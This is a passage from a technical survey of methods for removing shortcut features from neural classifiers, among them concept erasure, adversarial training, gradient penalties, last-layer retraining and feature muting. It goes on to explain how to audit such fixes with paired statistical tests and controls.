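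He and colleagues found such leakage in all four image models they tested on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. The gap between testing on all images and testing within each class grew with the correlation between the attributes. They propose equalising the means within each class instead. On chest X-rays in which drainage tubes were strongly associated with a collapsed lung, this recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. Fitting this method requires labels for both the class and the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar refinement, training each INLP probe on examples from one randomly chosen class.

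In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) also try to prevent nonlinear classifiers from detecting the concept. They repeatedly change the representations using signals from a classifier that predicts the concept, but keep them within the region that representations of natural inputs occupy. Their best version outperformed earlier nonlinear erasure methods. They warn that removing a concept still risks damaging correlated concepts.

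### How removal can make a fair classifier unfair

Kumar and colleagues show that projection can introduce a shortcut into a classifier that didn't use one. Let a representation have a task coordinate z_m and a concept coordinate z_p. A fair classifier uses only z_m and predicts the positive class when it is above zero. Ideally, a probe for the concept would point along (0, 1). But a probe can have a larger margin if it also uses z_m, for the same reason that a bird classifier can gain from using the background. Suppose it points along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it out gives

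$$\begin{pmatrix} z_m' \\ z_p' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} z_m \\ z_p \end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier still uses the first coordinate, which is now 0.64 z_m − 0.48 z_p. The table shows two examples that differ only in the concept.

| Example (z_m, z_p) | Score before | Score after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 0.64 − 1.44 = −0.80 | Wrong |
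| (1, −3) | 1 | 0.64 + 1.44 = 2.08 | Right |

The two examples had the same score before the projection, but afterwards the concept determines the answer. Retraining the readout can't repair this, because only the combination 0.8 z_m − 0.6 z_p remains of the two coordinates. A second projection along that direction would set every representation to zero.

Their theorem generalises the example. It assumes that the representation keeps task and concept features in separate coordinates and that the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly, which should make removal easy. If the task features separate the concept's values among the examples nearest the ideal probe's boundary, then:

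- **Mixing.** The first projection mixes task and concept features, and later projections can't undo the damage. If the probe uses only task features, the projection damages those and leaves the concept untouched.
- **Collapse.** Each further projection shortens the representations unless the new probe adds no new direction. After enough rounds, nothing may remain.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on real models by applying INLP, without retraining, to clean classifiers, which don't use the concept. A good removal method should have left these classifiers almost unchanged.

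| Dataset | Task | Concept removed | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Length | 50%, random guessing |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words | Random guessing |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Under 60% |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race | Under 60% |

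On MultiNLI, accuracy collapsed except when the task and concept were uncorrelated in the data. On the synthetic text, it collapsed at every level of correlation, and sooner when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In one synthetic dataset, the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of examples. When the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing only the sentence length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

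These results undermine a common test for reliance. In amnesic probing, an auditor removes a concept with INLP and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model used it. But clean classifiers also lose accuracy, so the drop doesn't prove reliance. Projecting out the difference of means has the same problem. It raises the error of a classifier that uses only the bird from 2.3% to about 36% on the Waterbirds training mix. An auditor who uses such a test should first run the same removal on a clean classifier.

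### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal trains the network against a probe, called the adversary, as in the gradient reversal that Brown and colleagues used to suppress age. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that an attribute can remain recoverable even when the adversary fails to predict it. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better. This happened across several tasks, demographic attributes and datasets.

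A second theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives one reason why the method can fail. Under their assumptions, there is a representation that still depends on the concept but gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy as a clean one. It also has a larger margin on the main task, so training on that task favours the representation with the shortcut.

In their experiments, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero. It produced no significant reduction on the two Twitter datasets, and when they started from a classifier that did not rely on the concept, it introduced that reliance. They also caution that a probe's success after removal does not prove the concept is still present. If the task and concept labels agree in 80% of examples, a probe can reach 80% accuracy using only legitimate task features.

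### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

Developers can also train the model to ignore a concept without erasing it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\left(\nabla s(z)^\top v\right)^2$$

The expression in brackets is the score's sensitivity along v. For a linear readout it is w·v, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 1.44 for the shortcut model with weights (1, 0.6) and 0.04 for a model with weights (1, 0.1). A larger λ pushes w·v closer to zero.

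This penalty also depends on choosing the right direction. If the direction is the difference of means, (1.67, 2), the clean classifier has a penalty of 2.8. A classifier with weights (1, −0.84) has no penalty, even though it gives the background a negative weight.

The penalty can target a single class, unlike a projection applied at test time. A collar may be a shortcut for hair colour but legitimate evidence for another class, such as a type of clothing. Dreyer and colleagues corrected networks that had learned from collars in CelebA, timestamps added to photographs, brightened X-rays and hidden patterns in pictures of skin lesions. Maps of the image regions that influenced each answer showed that their penalty reduced the influence of these features more reliably than the alternatives they tested. They froze the layers up to the chosen one because training them further could change the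 concept's direction.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, doesn't use a concept direction at all. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, apply it as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.
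3. Compute the representations of held-out examples and draw random subsets with equal numbers from each group.
4. Train a logistic regression on each of ten such subsets and average the weights.

In the linear example, bird and background are unrelated in the balanced subsets, so the best weight on the background is zero. The representation doesn't change, so a probe can predict the background from it as well as before.

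On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% by retraining the last layer. They also tested group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. It reached 90.6% alone and 90% after last-layer retraining. Since standard training provided equally useful features, they attribute most of group DRO's advantage to better weighting of features in the final layer.

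The method requires examples of every group. A dataset in which the shortcut always matches the label has no minority examples, so it can't provide the balanced subsets.

### Waterbirds with a perfect correlation

Fel and colleagues studied this harder case with a version of Waterbirds whose 2,066 training pictures showed every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. The background therefore predicted the training labels as well as the bird did. The test set had 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

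They estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each pasted onto both kinds of background, without using class labels. They then trained all layers of a DINOv2 network while penalising the output's dependence on that direction. Some penalties used the gradient, as in the formula above. Others compared the score before and after a change along the direction, such as replacing a picture's background component with another picture's.

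With penalties on the final representation, worst-group accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for standard training. This shows that a small number of paired pictures can supply information that the labels lack. Training with the penalties used these pairs as extra information, so the comparison doesn't show that the penalties make better use of the same data.

The quality of the direction also mattered here. In a test with a frozen network and one of the penalties, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the direction was the difference of means from the paired pictures, and about 80% when it was the weights of a logistic probe.

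#### How the background can reappear

When all layers are trainable, the network can avoid a penalty on a fixed direction by encoding the background along another one. Fel and colleagues observed this by recomputing the background's direction during training. It hardly moved without a penalty, but it moved away when they penalised the original direction, and the output could again depend on the background. Updating the penalised direction every 50 steps tracked this change and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

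Even with updates, the effect on the representation depended on the penalty. Penalising the gradient alone kept pictures with land backgrounds separate from those with water backgrounds in the representation, so the network still encoded the background. When the penalty multiplied the gradient by the size of the background component, the network could also lower the penalty by shrinking that component. The average representations for land and water then merged within each class.

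They also applied LEACE at the ninth layer while continuing to train the whole network. The table gives the AUC for detecting the background at that layer, where 0.5 is chance.

| Background detector | AUC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Original direction | 0.44 |
| New linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe | Above 0.98 |

Within two further layers, linear probes could read the background again. LEACE had equalised the mean activations on land and water, but the activations still varied together differently on the two backgrounds. For example, suppose two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often on land, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often on water. Both backgrounds have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. The next layer can compute the absolute value of their sum, which is 2 on land and 0 on water, and a linear probe can then read the background from that number.

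An auditor who linearly erases the background from a middle layer and sees no change in the output can't conclude that the model ignores the background, because later layers may make it linearly readable again. The LEACE paper proposes erasing the concept at every layer in turn, which at least removes any linearly readable information that reappears.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates the concept direction from the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, then modifies the gradients during training so that the model doesn't learn the spurious correlation. The concept stays in the representation, where it may still be useful for the task.

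### Late corrections can leave the cue's influence

The depth at which a correction is applied also matters. Wang and Lu define lock-in as the depth at which replacing the activations at a cue's original position no longer removes its influence. In their tests on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a set of composite car pictures, lock-in typically occurred 57% to 66% of the way through the network. The best correction before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher than the best correction after it. Some difference is expected given the definition of lock-in.

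They also measured how much of the background's influence remained after several fixes. Their cue residual is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities after a fix and those for the same picture without the cue, divided by the same distance before the fix. A residual of zero means the cue has no remaining effect. The Waterbirds results are averages over two types of network.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Cue residual |
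|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 0.89 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 0.61 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 |
| Removing the cue from the picture | 85.7% | 0.36 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 |

Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points but left most of the background's influence on the probabilities. Removing the cue from the picture reduced that influence more than retraining did, but worst-group accuracy was lower. Higher worst-group accuracy therefore does not reliably indicate that the model depends less on the background.

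Evidence Reset is Wang and Lu's own method. For each picture, it chooses a layer before lock-in and replaces the activations at the cue's position with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. Its low residual is not very surprising, because they trained it to reproduce the predictions for cue-free pictures. It also needs a mask showing where the cue is. The residuals call for some caution because, by the stated definition, an unmodified network should have a residual of 1, so the 0.89 for standard training must come from a slightly different calculation.

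### Muting features in a sparse autoencoder

A single activation often responds to both the bird and the background, so switching it off damages the core feature too. In the 2026 conference paper *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues first separated the two with a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites a representation as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any one picture, and then reconstructs the original representation from the list. They computed each feature's correlation with the shortcut, set the 1% with the highest correlations to zero and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged final layer.

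The method was tested on Waterbirds and on skin lesion images, where half of the benign training images but only 0.5% of the malignant ones contained a coloured bandage. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 and with 200 labelled images per group.

| Data and network | Unchanged | Muting (25 / 200 labels) | Last-layer retraining (25 / 200 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% / 83.6% | 78.4% / 83.4% |
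| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% / 50.3% | 58.4% / 57.0% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% / 74.8% | 20.6% / 73.0% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% / 58.9% | 47.0% / 66.1% |

Muting had its clearest advantage on the skin lesions with ResNet-50 and few labels. It needs only enough labels to rank the features, while last-layer retraining has to fit a new classifier. On Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older network, muting did worse than retraining. Each test group had only 100 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

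The labelled pictures included equal numbers from each group, so features for the bird were uncorrelated with the background, which prevents the slanted direction. Ahsan and colleagues found that for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed roughly level until they had muted more than 70% of the features. This makes the method easy to tune, but it suggests that many of the features had little effect on the answer. Muting the same number of randomly chosen features would test whether the gains depend on choosing the ones correlated with the shortcut.

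### Language models

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) tested a related penalty on two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Singh trained one linear probe for the task and another for the shortcut, and measured their alignment by the absolute cosine similarity of their weights. The penalty discourages the last layer's representations from varying together along the two probe directions, which Singh updated every ten training steps.

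The first shortcut was capitalisation in film reviews, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The second was the number of words two sentences share, in a task that asks whether one follows from the other. In both cases, 99% of the training examples followed the shortcut. The table gives the accuracy on test data without the correlation.

| Shortcut | Model | Standard training | With penalty |
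|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Shared words | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |

For capitalisation, the alignment fell from 0.28 to 0.07 with Llama and from 0.23 to 0.05 with Gemma. However, all four gains are exactly 10.0 percentage points, which would be very unlikely for separate training runs. Singh used only one random seed, so the size of the effect needs confirmation.

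The penalty didn't help with a third shortcut, in which positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A probe could easily detect the prefix, but the prefix's direction was almost perpendicular to the task's, with an alignment below 0.01. Singh concludes that alignment indicates when a shortcut is harmful and when the penalty is worth using.

However, in the experiments that varied the strength of the shortcuts, when 99% of the training reviews had the prefix, Llama's accuracy was about 30 points higher on reviews with it than on reviews without it. A model can rely on a shortcut even when the shortcut's direction is perpendicular to the task feature's direction, because a readout can add the two together. In the linear example, the bird and background directions are perpendicular, and the classifier with weights (1, 0.6) uses both. Reliance depends on w·v,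 which the angle between two probes doesn't measure.

### Large pretrained models with two shortcuts

Developers often keep a large pretrained model such as CLIP fixed and train only a linear classifier on its representations. Several methods try to remove shortcuts from these representations using text. A language model generates descriptions of likely shortcuts from the class names, and the method suppresses the directions that CLIP assigns to those descriptions.

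In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested this on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts: the background and a second object placed near the car. They trained the same kind of linear classifier with and without the corrections.

| Correction | Worst-group accuracy, suggested shortcuts | Worst-group accuracy, true shortcuts named |
|---|---|---|
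| None | 38.71% | – |
| PRISM | 3.23% | 17.74% |
| RoboShot | 8.06% | – |
| PRISM-mini | 11.29% | 20.97% |

Every correction lowered worst-group accuracy, and naming the true shortcuts recovered only part of the loss. The figures in the table are all multiples of 1/62, so the worst group probably has about 62 pictures. Even PRISM-mini with the true shortcuts got about 11 fewer pictures right than the uncorrected classifier, so a difference of one or two pictures matters little here.

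Mertia and colleagues suggest that the results are poor because the shortcuts overlap. The text directions for the background and the second object have a cosine of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other, and the classifier can rely more on what remains. But overlap alone doesn't explain why the results are worse than with no correction. Even with the true shortcuts named, PRISM-mini also lowered overall accuracy from 81.18% to 76.61%, which suggests that the projection removed information about the cars too.

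Their alternative doesn't require a description of the shortcuts. They found that, among pairs of pictures from different classes, 94.8% of the most similar pairs shared at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. They therefore learn a linear map that moves these similar pairs apart and keeps pictures of the same class together. They assume that pictures from different classes look alike to the model mainly because of shortcuts. If the classes are hard to tell apart, the most similar pairs could instead be similar in their core features.

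## How can one tell whether a fix reduced shortcut errors in particular?

In Wang and Lu's tests, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points, but the background kept most of its influence on the predictions. A fix that helps a network recognise blurred birds can raise worst-group accuracy as much as one that stops it from using the background. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to compare the network's predictions on individual pictures before and after the fix.

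### Comparing the same pictures before and after

The comparison needs a set of conflict examples and a second version of each with a neutral cue, such as a plain grey background. It has five steps:

1. **Record the original answers.** Run the unfixed model on both versions of every picture and save its answers and scores.
2. **Apply the fix.** Run the fixed model on exactly the same pictures.
3. **Sort the errors.** Count the shortcut-consistent errors on the conflict versions separately from all other errors.
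4. **List the changes.** Note which errors the fix repaired and which it newly made.
5. **Subtract the baseline.** Compute the excess by subtracting the shortcut-class answers on the neutral versions.

The following example is invented. A classifier distinguishes several kinds of bird, and an auditor tests two fixes on 600 conflict images.

| | Before | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 88% | 88% |
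| All errors | 150 | 72 | 72 |
| Shortcut-consistent errors | 100 | 20 | 62 |
| Other errors | 50 | 52 | 10 |
| Shortcut's class chosen with a neutral cue | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Excess | 90 | 10 | 56 |

Both fixes score 88%, but fix A removes 80 of the 90 excess errors and fix B removes only 34. Most of fix B's improvement comes from reducing other errors, perhaps because it helps the model recognise birds in general.

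The list of changes adds detail that the totals hide:

| Change | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-consistent errors repaired | 78 | 44 |
| Other errors repaired | 12 | 40 |
| New shortcut-consistent errors | 3 | 5 |
| New errors of other kinds | 9 | 1 |
| Net fall in errors | 78 | 78 |

Under fix A, six images stayed wrong but changed from shortcut-consistent errors to other errors. On those images, the model stopped choosing the background's class but still failed to recognise the bird. Fix A also introduced 12 new errors, which the auditor should examine because the fix may have damaged a useful feature. The auditor should run the same comparison on images with a matching cue, since a fix can add errors there too.

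### Testing whether the change is larger than chance

Because both models see the same pictures, only the pictures on which they differ carry information about which is better. McNemar's test uses this fact. If a fix repairs r errors and makes m new ones, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(r-m)^2}{r+m}$$

The test statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of tests when there is no real difference. It is 78²/102, or 59.6, for fix A and 78²/90, or 67.6, for fix B. Both improvements in accuracy are therefore far larger than chance would explain, but the test does not show which errors the fixes repaired.

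The auditor can also apply McNemar's test to shortcut-consistent errors alone. Suppose 14 images have such an error under both fixes, 6 only under fix A and 48 only under fix B. The statistic comparing A with B is (48 − 6)²/(48 + 6), or about 32.7. Computed on all errors, the statistic is zero, because the two fixes leave the same total number of errors.

With few differing pictures, the auditor should compute the p-value from the binomial distribution. Let N be r + m and k the smaller of the two counts:

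$$p_{\text{exact}} = 2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\frac{1}{2^N}, \qquad p_{\text{mid}} = p_{\text{exact}} - \binom{N}{k}\frac{1}{2^N}$$

For nine repaired errors and two new ones, McNemar's test gives an exact p-value of 0.065 and a mid-p value of 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the mid-p version because the exact one is too conservative. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found the exact version slightly too conservative in simulations.

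Neither version works for the excess, which combines answers to two versions of each image. An image contributes 1 to the excess if the model picks the shortcut's class only on the conflict version, −1 if it does so only on the neutral version, and 0 otherwise. If d_i is the difference between two models in image i's contribution, the total difference and its standard error over n images are

$$\Delta = \sum_i d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2 - \frac{\Delta^2}{n}}$$

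The next table continues the invented example.

| Comparison | Images with d = 1 | Images with d = −1 | Difference in excess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before minus fix A | 87 | 7 | 80 | 62 to 98 |
| Before minus fix B | 47 | 13 | 34 | 19 to 49 |
| Fix B minus fix A | 54 | 8 | 46 | 31 to 61 |

The last row is direct evidence that fix A removed more shortcut errors than fix B. Comparing the first two intervals is a less sensitive test because it ignores the pairing between A and B.

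A paired bootstrap gives similar intervals without the formula. The auditor draws 600 images at random with replacement, keeps all the answers for each image together, recomputes the difference, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the same bird appears in several images, the auditor should sample birds instead of images.

According to *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, the bootstrap is overconfident when few pairs differ. For example, if a fix corrects five errors in 600 images and introduces no new ones, the bootstrap p-value is about 0.013, while the exact test gives 0.063.

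All these tests compare individual trained models, so supporting a claim about a method also requires doing several training runs and repeating the whole comparison for each.

### Tasks with two classes

With only two classes, every error on a conflict example is shortcut-consistent, so sorting the answers doesn't help. The auditor instead uses paired cue swaps to count shortcut-dependent errors.

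Suppose fix C lowers the linear shortcut model's background weight from 0.6 to 0.2, and fix D keeps that weight at 0.6 but lowers the core noise from 0.5 to 0.22 by making the model recognise birds more precisely. The table shows the results for 1,000 minority birds.

| | Before | Fix C | Fix D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 218 | 55 | 55 |
| Errors that remain with a neutral background | 26 | 23 | 0 |
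| Shortcut-dependent errors | 192 | 32 | 55 |
| Change in score, land to water | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The swaps show that the fixes leave different kinds of errors, and that fix D removed 137 shortcut-dependent errors without reducing reliance on the shortcut. Most of the original errors depended on both the shortcut and weak recognition, so better recognition was enough to correct them.

The same could be true of fix B in the example with several classes. A fall in the excess shows that the shortcut causes fewer errors, but the auditor needs the change in score to tell whether the model relies on the shortcut less. The auditor should compare this change with the effect of changing the bird, because a fix can also shrink all the scores together.

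### Four controls

Even a large fall in the excess may not be due to the part of the fix intended to cause it. A typical fix removes a direction, retrains a classifier, balances the data and chooses new settings all at once. Controls measure the effect of each part separately.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove random directions of equal size | Any similar disturbance would have helped |
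| Retrain without removing anything | The new data or new final layer caused the gain |
| Balance only the classes | The model had favoured a common class |
| Match the decision thresholds | The fix only moved the boundary between classes |

The auditor should run the same before-and-after comparison on each control. If retraining alone also lowers the excess from 90 to 10, removing the direction added no measurable benefit.

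#### Random directions

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a control that removes as many random directions as the method under test removes. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer applied this control to BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). They removed grammatical information from BERT's representations and measured how well the model still predicted words. Its accuracy before the removal was 94.1%.

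| Information removed | INLP | Random, same number | Difference of means | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, so INLP's large effect is not evidence that BERT relied on the grammatical information. INLP used 779 and 765 directions, and the usual BERT representation has 768 numbers, so removing that many directions at random leaves almost nothing. The difference of means needed only 41 and 45 directions, and removing the same number at random had almost no effect.

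Removing random directions can disturb the representations less than removing the same number of concept directions, because a random direction usually carries much less of the variation between pictures. For a stricter control, the auditor can choose random directions whose removal changes the representations by the same average amount as removing the concept directions.

Comparing the fix with one random removal is also not enough, because the result can depend heavily on which directions are drawn. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that a classifier using only three random directions could match the original accuracy or fall far below it. An auditor might therefore compare the fix with 99 random removals. If none of them lowers the excess as much as the fix does, the p-value is 0.01.

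#### Retraining and class balance

The UrbanCars results described earlier show why a retraining control is important. Mertia and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier did better on its own than with any of the corrections. Retraining can also raise the score when nobody removes a shortcut or labels the groups.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, retrained final layers on held-out data with different kinds of balance. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

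| Final layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained, classes balanced in training | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Retrained, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Retrained, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Retrained, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes achieved about 70% of the gain from balancing the groups on CelebA, 94% on CivilComments, and all of it on Waterbirds, with gains measured from the unbalanced result. An auditor who compared only the unbalanced and group-balanced versions could wrongly credit the whole gain to breaking the link between label and shortcut.

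LaBonte and colleagues also reported a "free lunch". They trained a network on 95% of the data and retrained its final layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. On three of the four datasets, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over ordinary class-balanced training on all the data. They could not explain the gain, because the minority groups were just as rare in the 5% as in the 95%.

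Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining works and found evidence against their first hypothesis, neural collapse. Full collapse, in which the training examples of each class converge on a single point in the representation, did not occur in any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. They had suspected that the majority groups would largely determine where that point lies, and that fresh data might correct the resulting classifier.

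They then varied the group ratio (minority group size divided by majority group size) from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out data, keeping the total amount of data the same. For a fair comparison, the networks without retraining also got the held-out data.

Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data had a better group ratio than the training data, and a worse ratio lowered it. Retraining with a given ratio also produced accuracy similar to that of ordinary training with the same ratio. The correlation between the two accuracies averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI.

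Hill and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains from retraining came mainly from better balance. On CelebA and CivilComments, the networks without retraining had done badly because of how the researchers balanced the classes. On Waterbirds, the held-out data usually come from the validation set, where the groups are more balanced than in the training set. Hill and colleagues leave open how better balance changes the final layer's use of core features and shortcuts, so even when retraining raises the score, auditors still need to count the shortcut errors to tell whether those fell.

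The method used to balance the classes can itself change the score. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compared discarding examples from the common class with showing the rare class more often or giving it more weight. On CelebA and CivilComments, the last two methods lost their advantage during long training, probably because the networks memorised the few minority examples in the rare class. Discarding examples harmed performance on Waterbirds, where it cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 and leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. The control should therefore balance the classes the same way the fix does.

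An auditor can also reverse the retraining test to find out whether a fix changed the earlier layers. This matters because a fix that changes only the final layer can lose its benefit when that layer is replaced. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) applies a fix, freezes the earlier layers, and trains a new final layer on biased data. On CelebA, group DRO combined with the paper's penalty on differences between the shortcut's values raised worst-group accuracy in this test from 40.7% to 64.1%, and a probe's accuracy at detecting gender fell from 92.5% to 72.2%.

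#### Decision thresholds

A fix can raise worst-group accuracy just by making the model predict a rare class more often. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiply each class's predicted score by a constant before picking the class with the highest score. They select the constants on validation data and leave the network unchanged.

| Dataset and training method | Worst-group accuracy | After rescaling |
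|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard | 34.5% | 82.8% |
| CelebA, Just Train Twice | 75.1% | 82.9% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds, standard | 76.3% | 81.6% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 88.0% | 89.1% |

On CelebA, Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to examples that an earlier model got wrong, is 41 points better than standard training before rescaling and 0.1 points better after it. Rescaling reduces Group DRO's advantage from 54 points to 7 on CelebA, but only from 12 to 8 on Waterbirds.

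The difference between the datasets makes sense. On CelebA, blond men are the only group with very low accuracy, and a lower threshold for "blond" raises their accuracy. Waterbirds has two groups with low accuracy, and they are in opposite classes, so a lower threshold for "waterbird" helps waterbirds on land but makes the model misclassify more landbirds on water.

Rescaling doesn't change how much the scores depend on the shortcut. To match thresholds fairly, the auditor can adjust both models by the same rule, for example by making each predict every class equally often on a separate set of neutral pictures. Any remaining difference in the excess can't be due to a general preference for one class.

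### Errors that move to another shortcut

A fix can also remove errors due to one shortcut and expose errors due to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this. Each picture shows a car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks.

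In training, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of pictures, independently. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, exactly one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. The test set contains every combination equally often.

One of the methods they tested discards training pictures until all groups are the same size. They ran it with labels for each shortcut alone and for both together. The accuracies below are calculated from the gaps they report.

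| Training | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Groups balanced by background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Groups balanced by object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Groups balanced by both | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing by background raised accuracy on the hardest pictures by 27 points but lowered it by 30 points on pictures where only the object was misleading. An auditor who looked only at the hardest pictures, or tested only the background, would have missed these new errors.

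Li and colleagues conclude that fixing one shortcut increases reliance on the other. The accuracies are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the fix removes one shortcut's effect and leaves reliance on the other unchanged. Suppose the car adds 1 to the score, each shortcut adds or subtracts 0.8, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a score below zero is an error. When only the object is misleading, the matching background cancels its effect and the error rate is 2.3%. If a fix removes the background's effect, the average score falls to 0.2 and the error rate rises to 34%, although the object's weight is still 0.8.

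If this explanation is right, a model that ignores the background should be equally accurate whether or not the background matches. The two accuracies after balancing by background, 56.2% and 56.8%, fit this expectation. To test whether reliance on the object increased, an auditor would change only the object against a neutral background and compare how much the score changes before and after the fix.

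The same study includes a paired test on ordinary photographs. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. The researchers added a similar transparent watermark to every validation picture, which lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so most of the new errors were probably labels other than "carton". The watermark may have hidden parts of the objects or looked unfamiliar. A meaningless mark of the same size would have provided a baseline for those effects.

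They then tested several fixes by retraining only the final layer.

| Fix | Accuracy change with watermark | Accuracy change on carton pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | −25.4 points | +30 points |
| Random watermarks in training | −5.8 points | +14 points |
| Varied textures in training | −25.9 points | +36 points |
| Varied backgrounds in training | −25.0 points | +36 points |
| Separate final layers for each change | −6.2 points | +10 points |

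Li and colleagues count the rise from 30 to 36 as increased reliance on the watermark. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the rise amounts to three pictures and could be chance. The reductions after training with random watermarks are much clearer. The last method in the table trains a final layer for each type of altered picture and combines the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, its accuracy fell by 5.9 points when both shortcuts were misleading, compared with 69.2 for standard training.

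### Measuring reliance separately from accuracy

Explanation-guided training uses a mask of the object to teach a network which parts of a picture to rely on. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether such training changes what networks rely on or only the maps that researchers use to explain the networks' answers.

They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background type or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. For accuracy, they used test pictures with randomly assigned shortcuts. For reliance, they showed the network either the clothing alone or the shortcut alone and subtracted the two accuracies:

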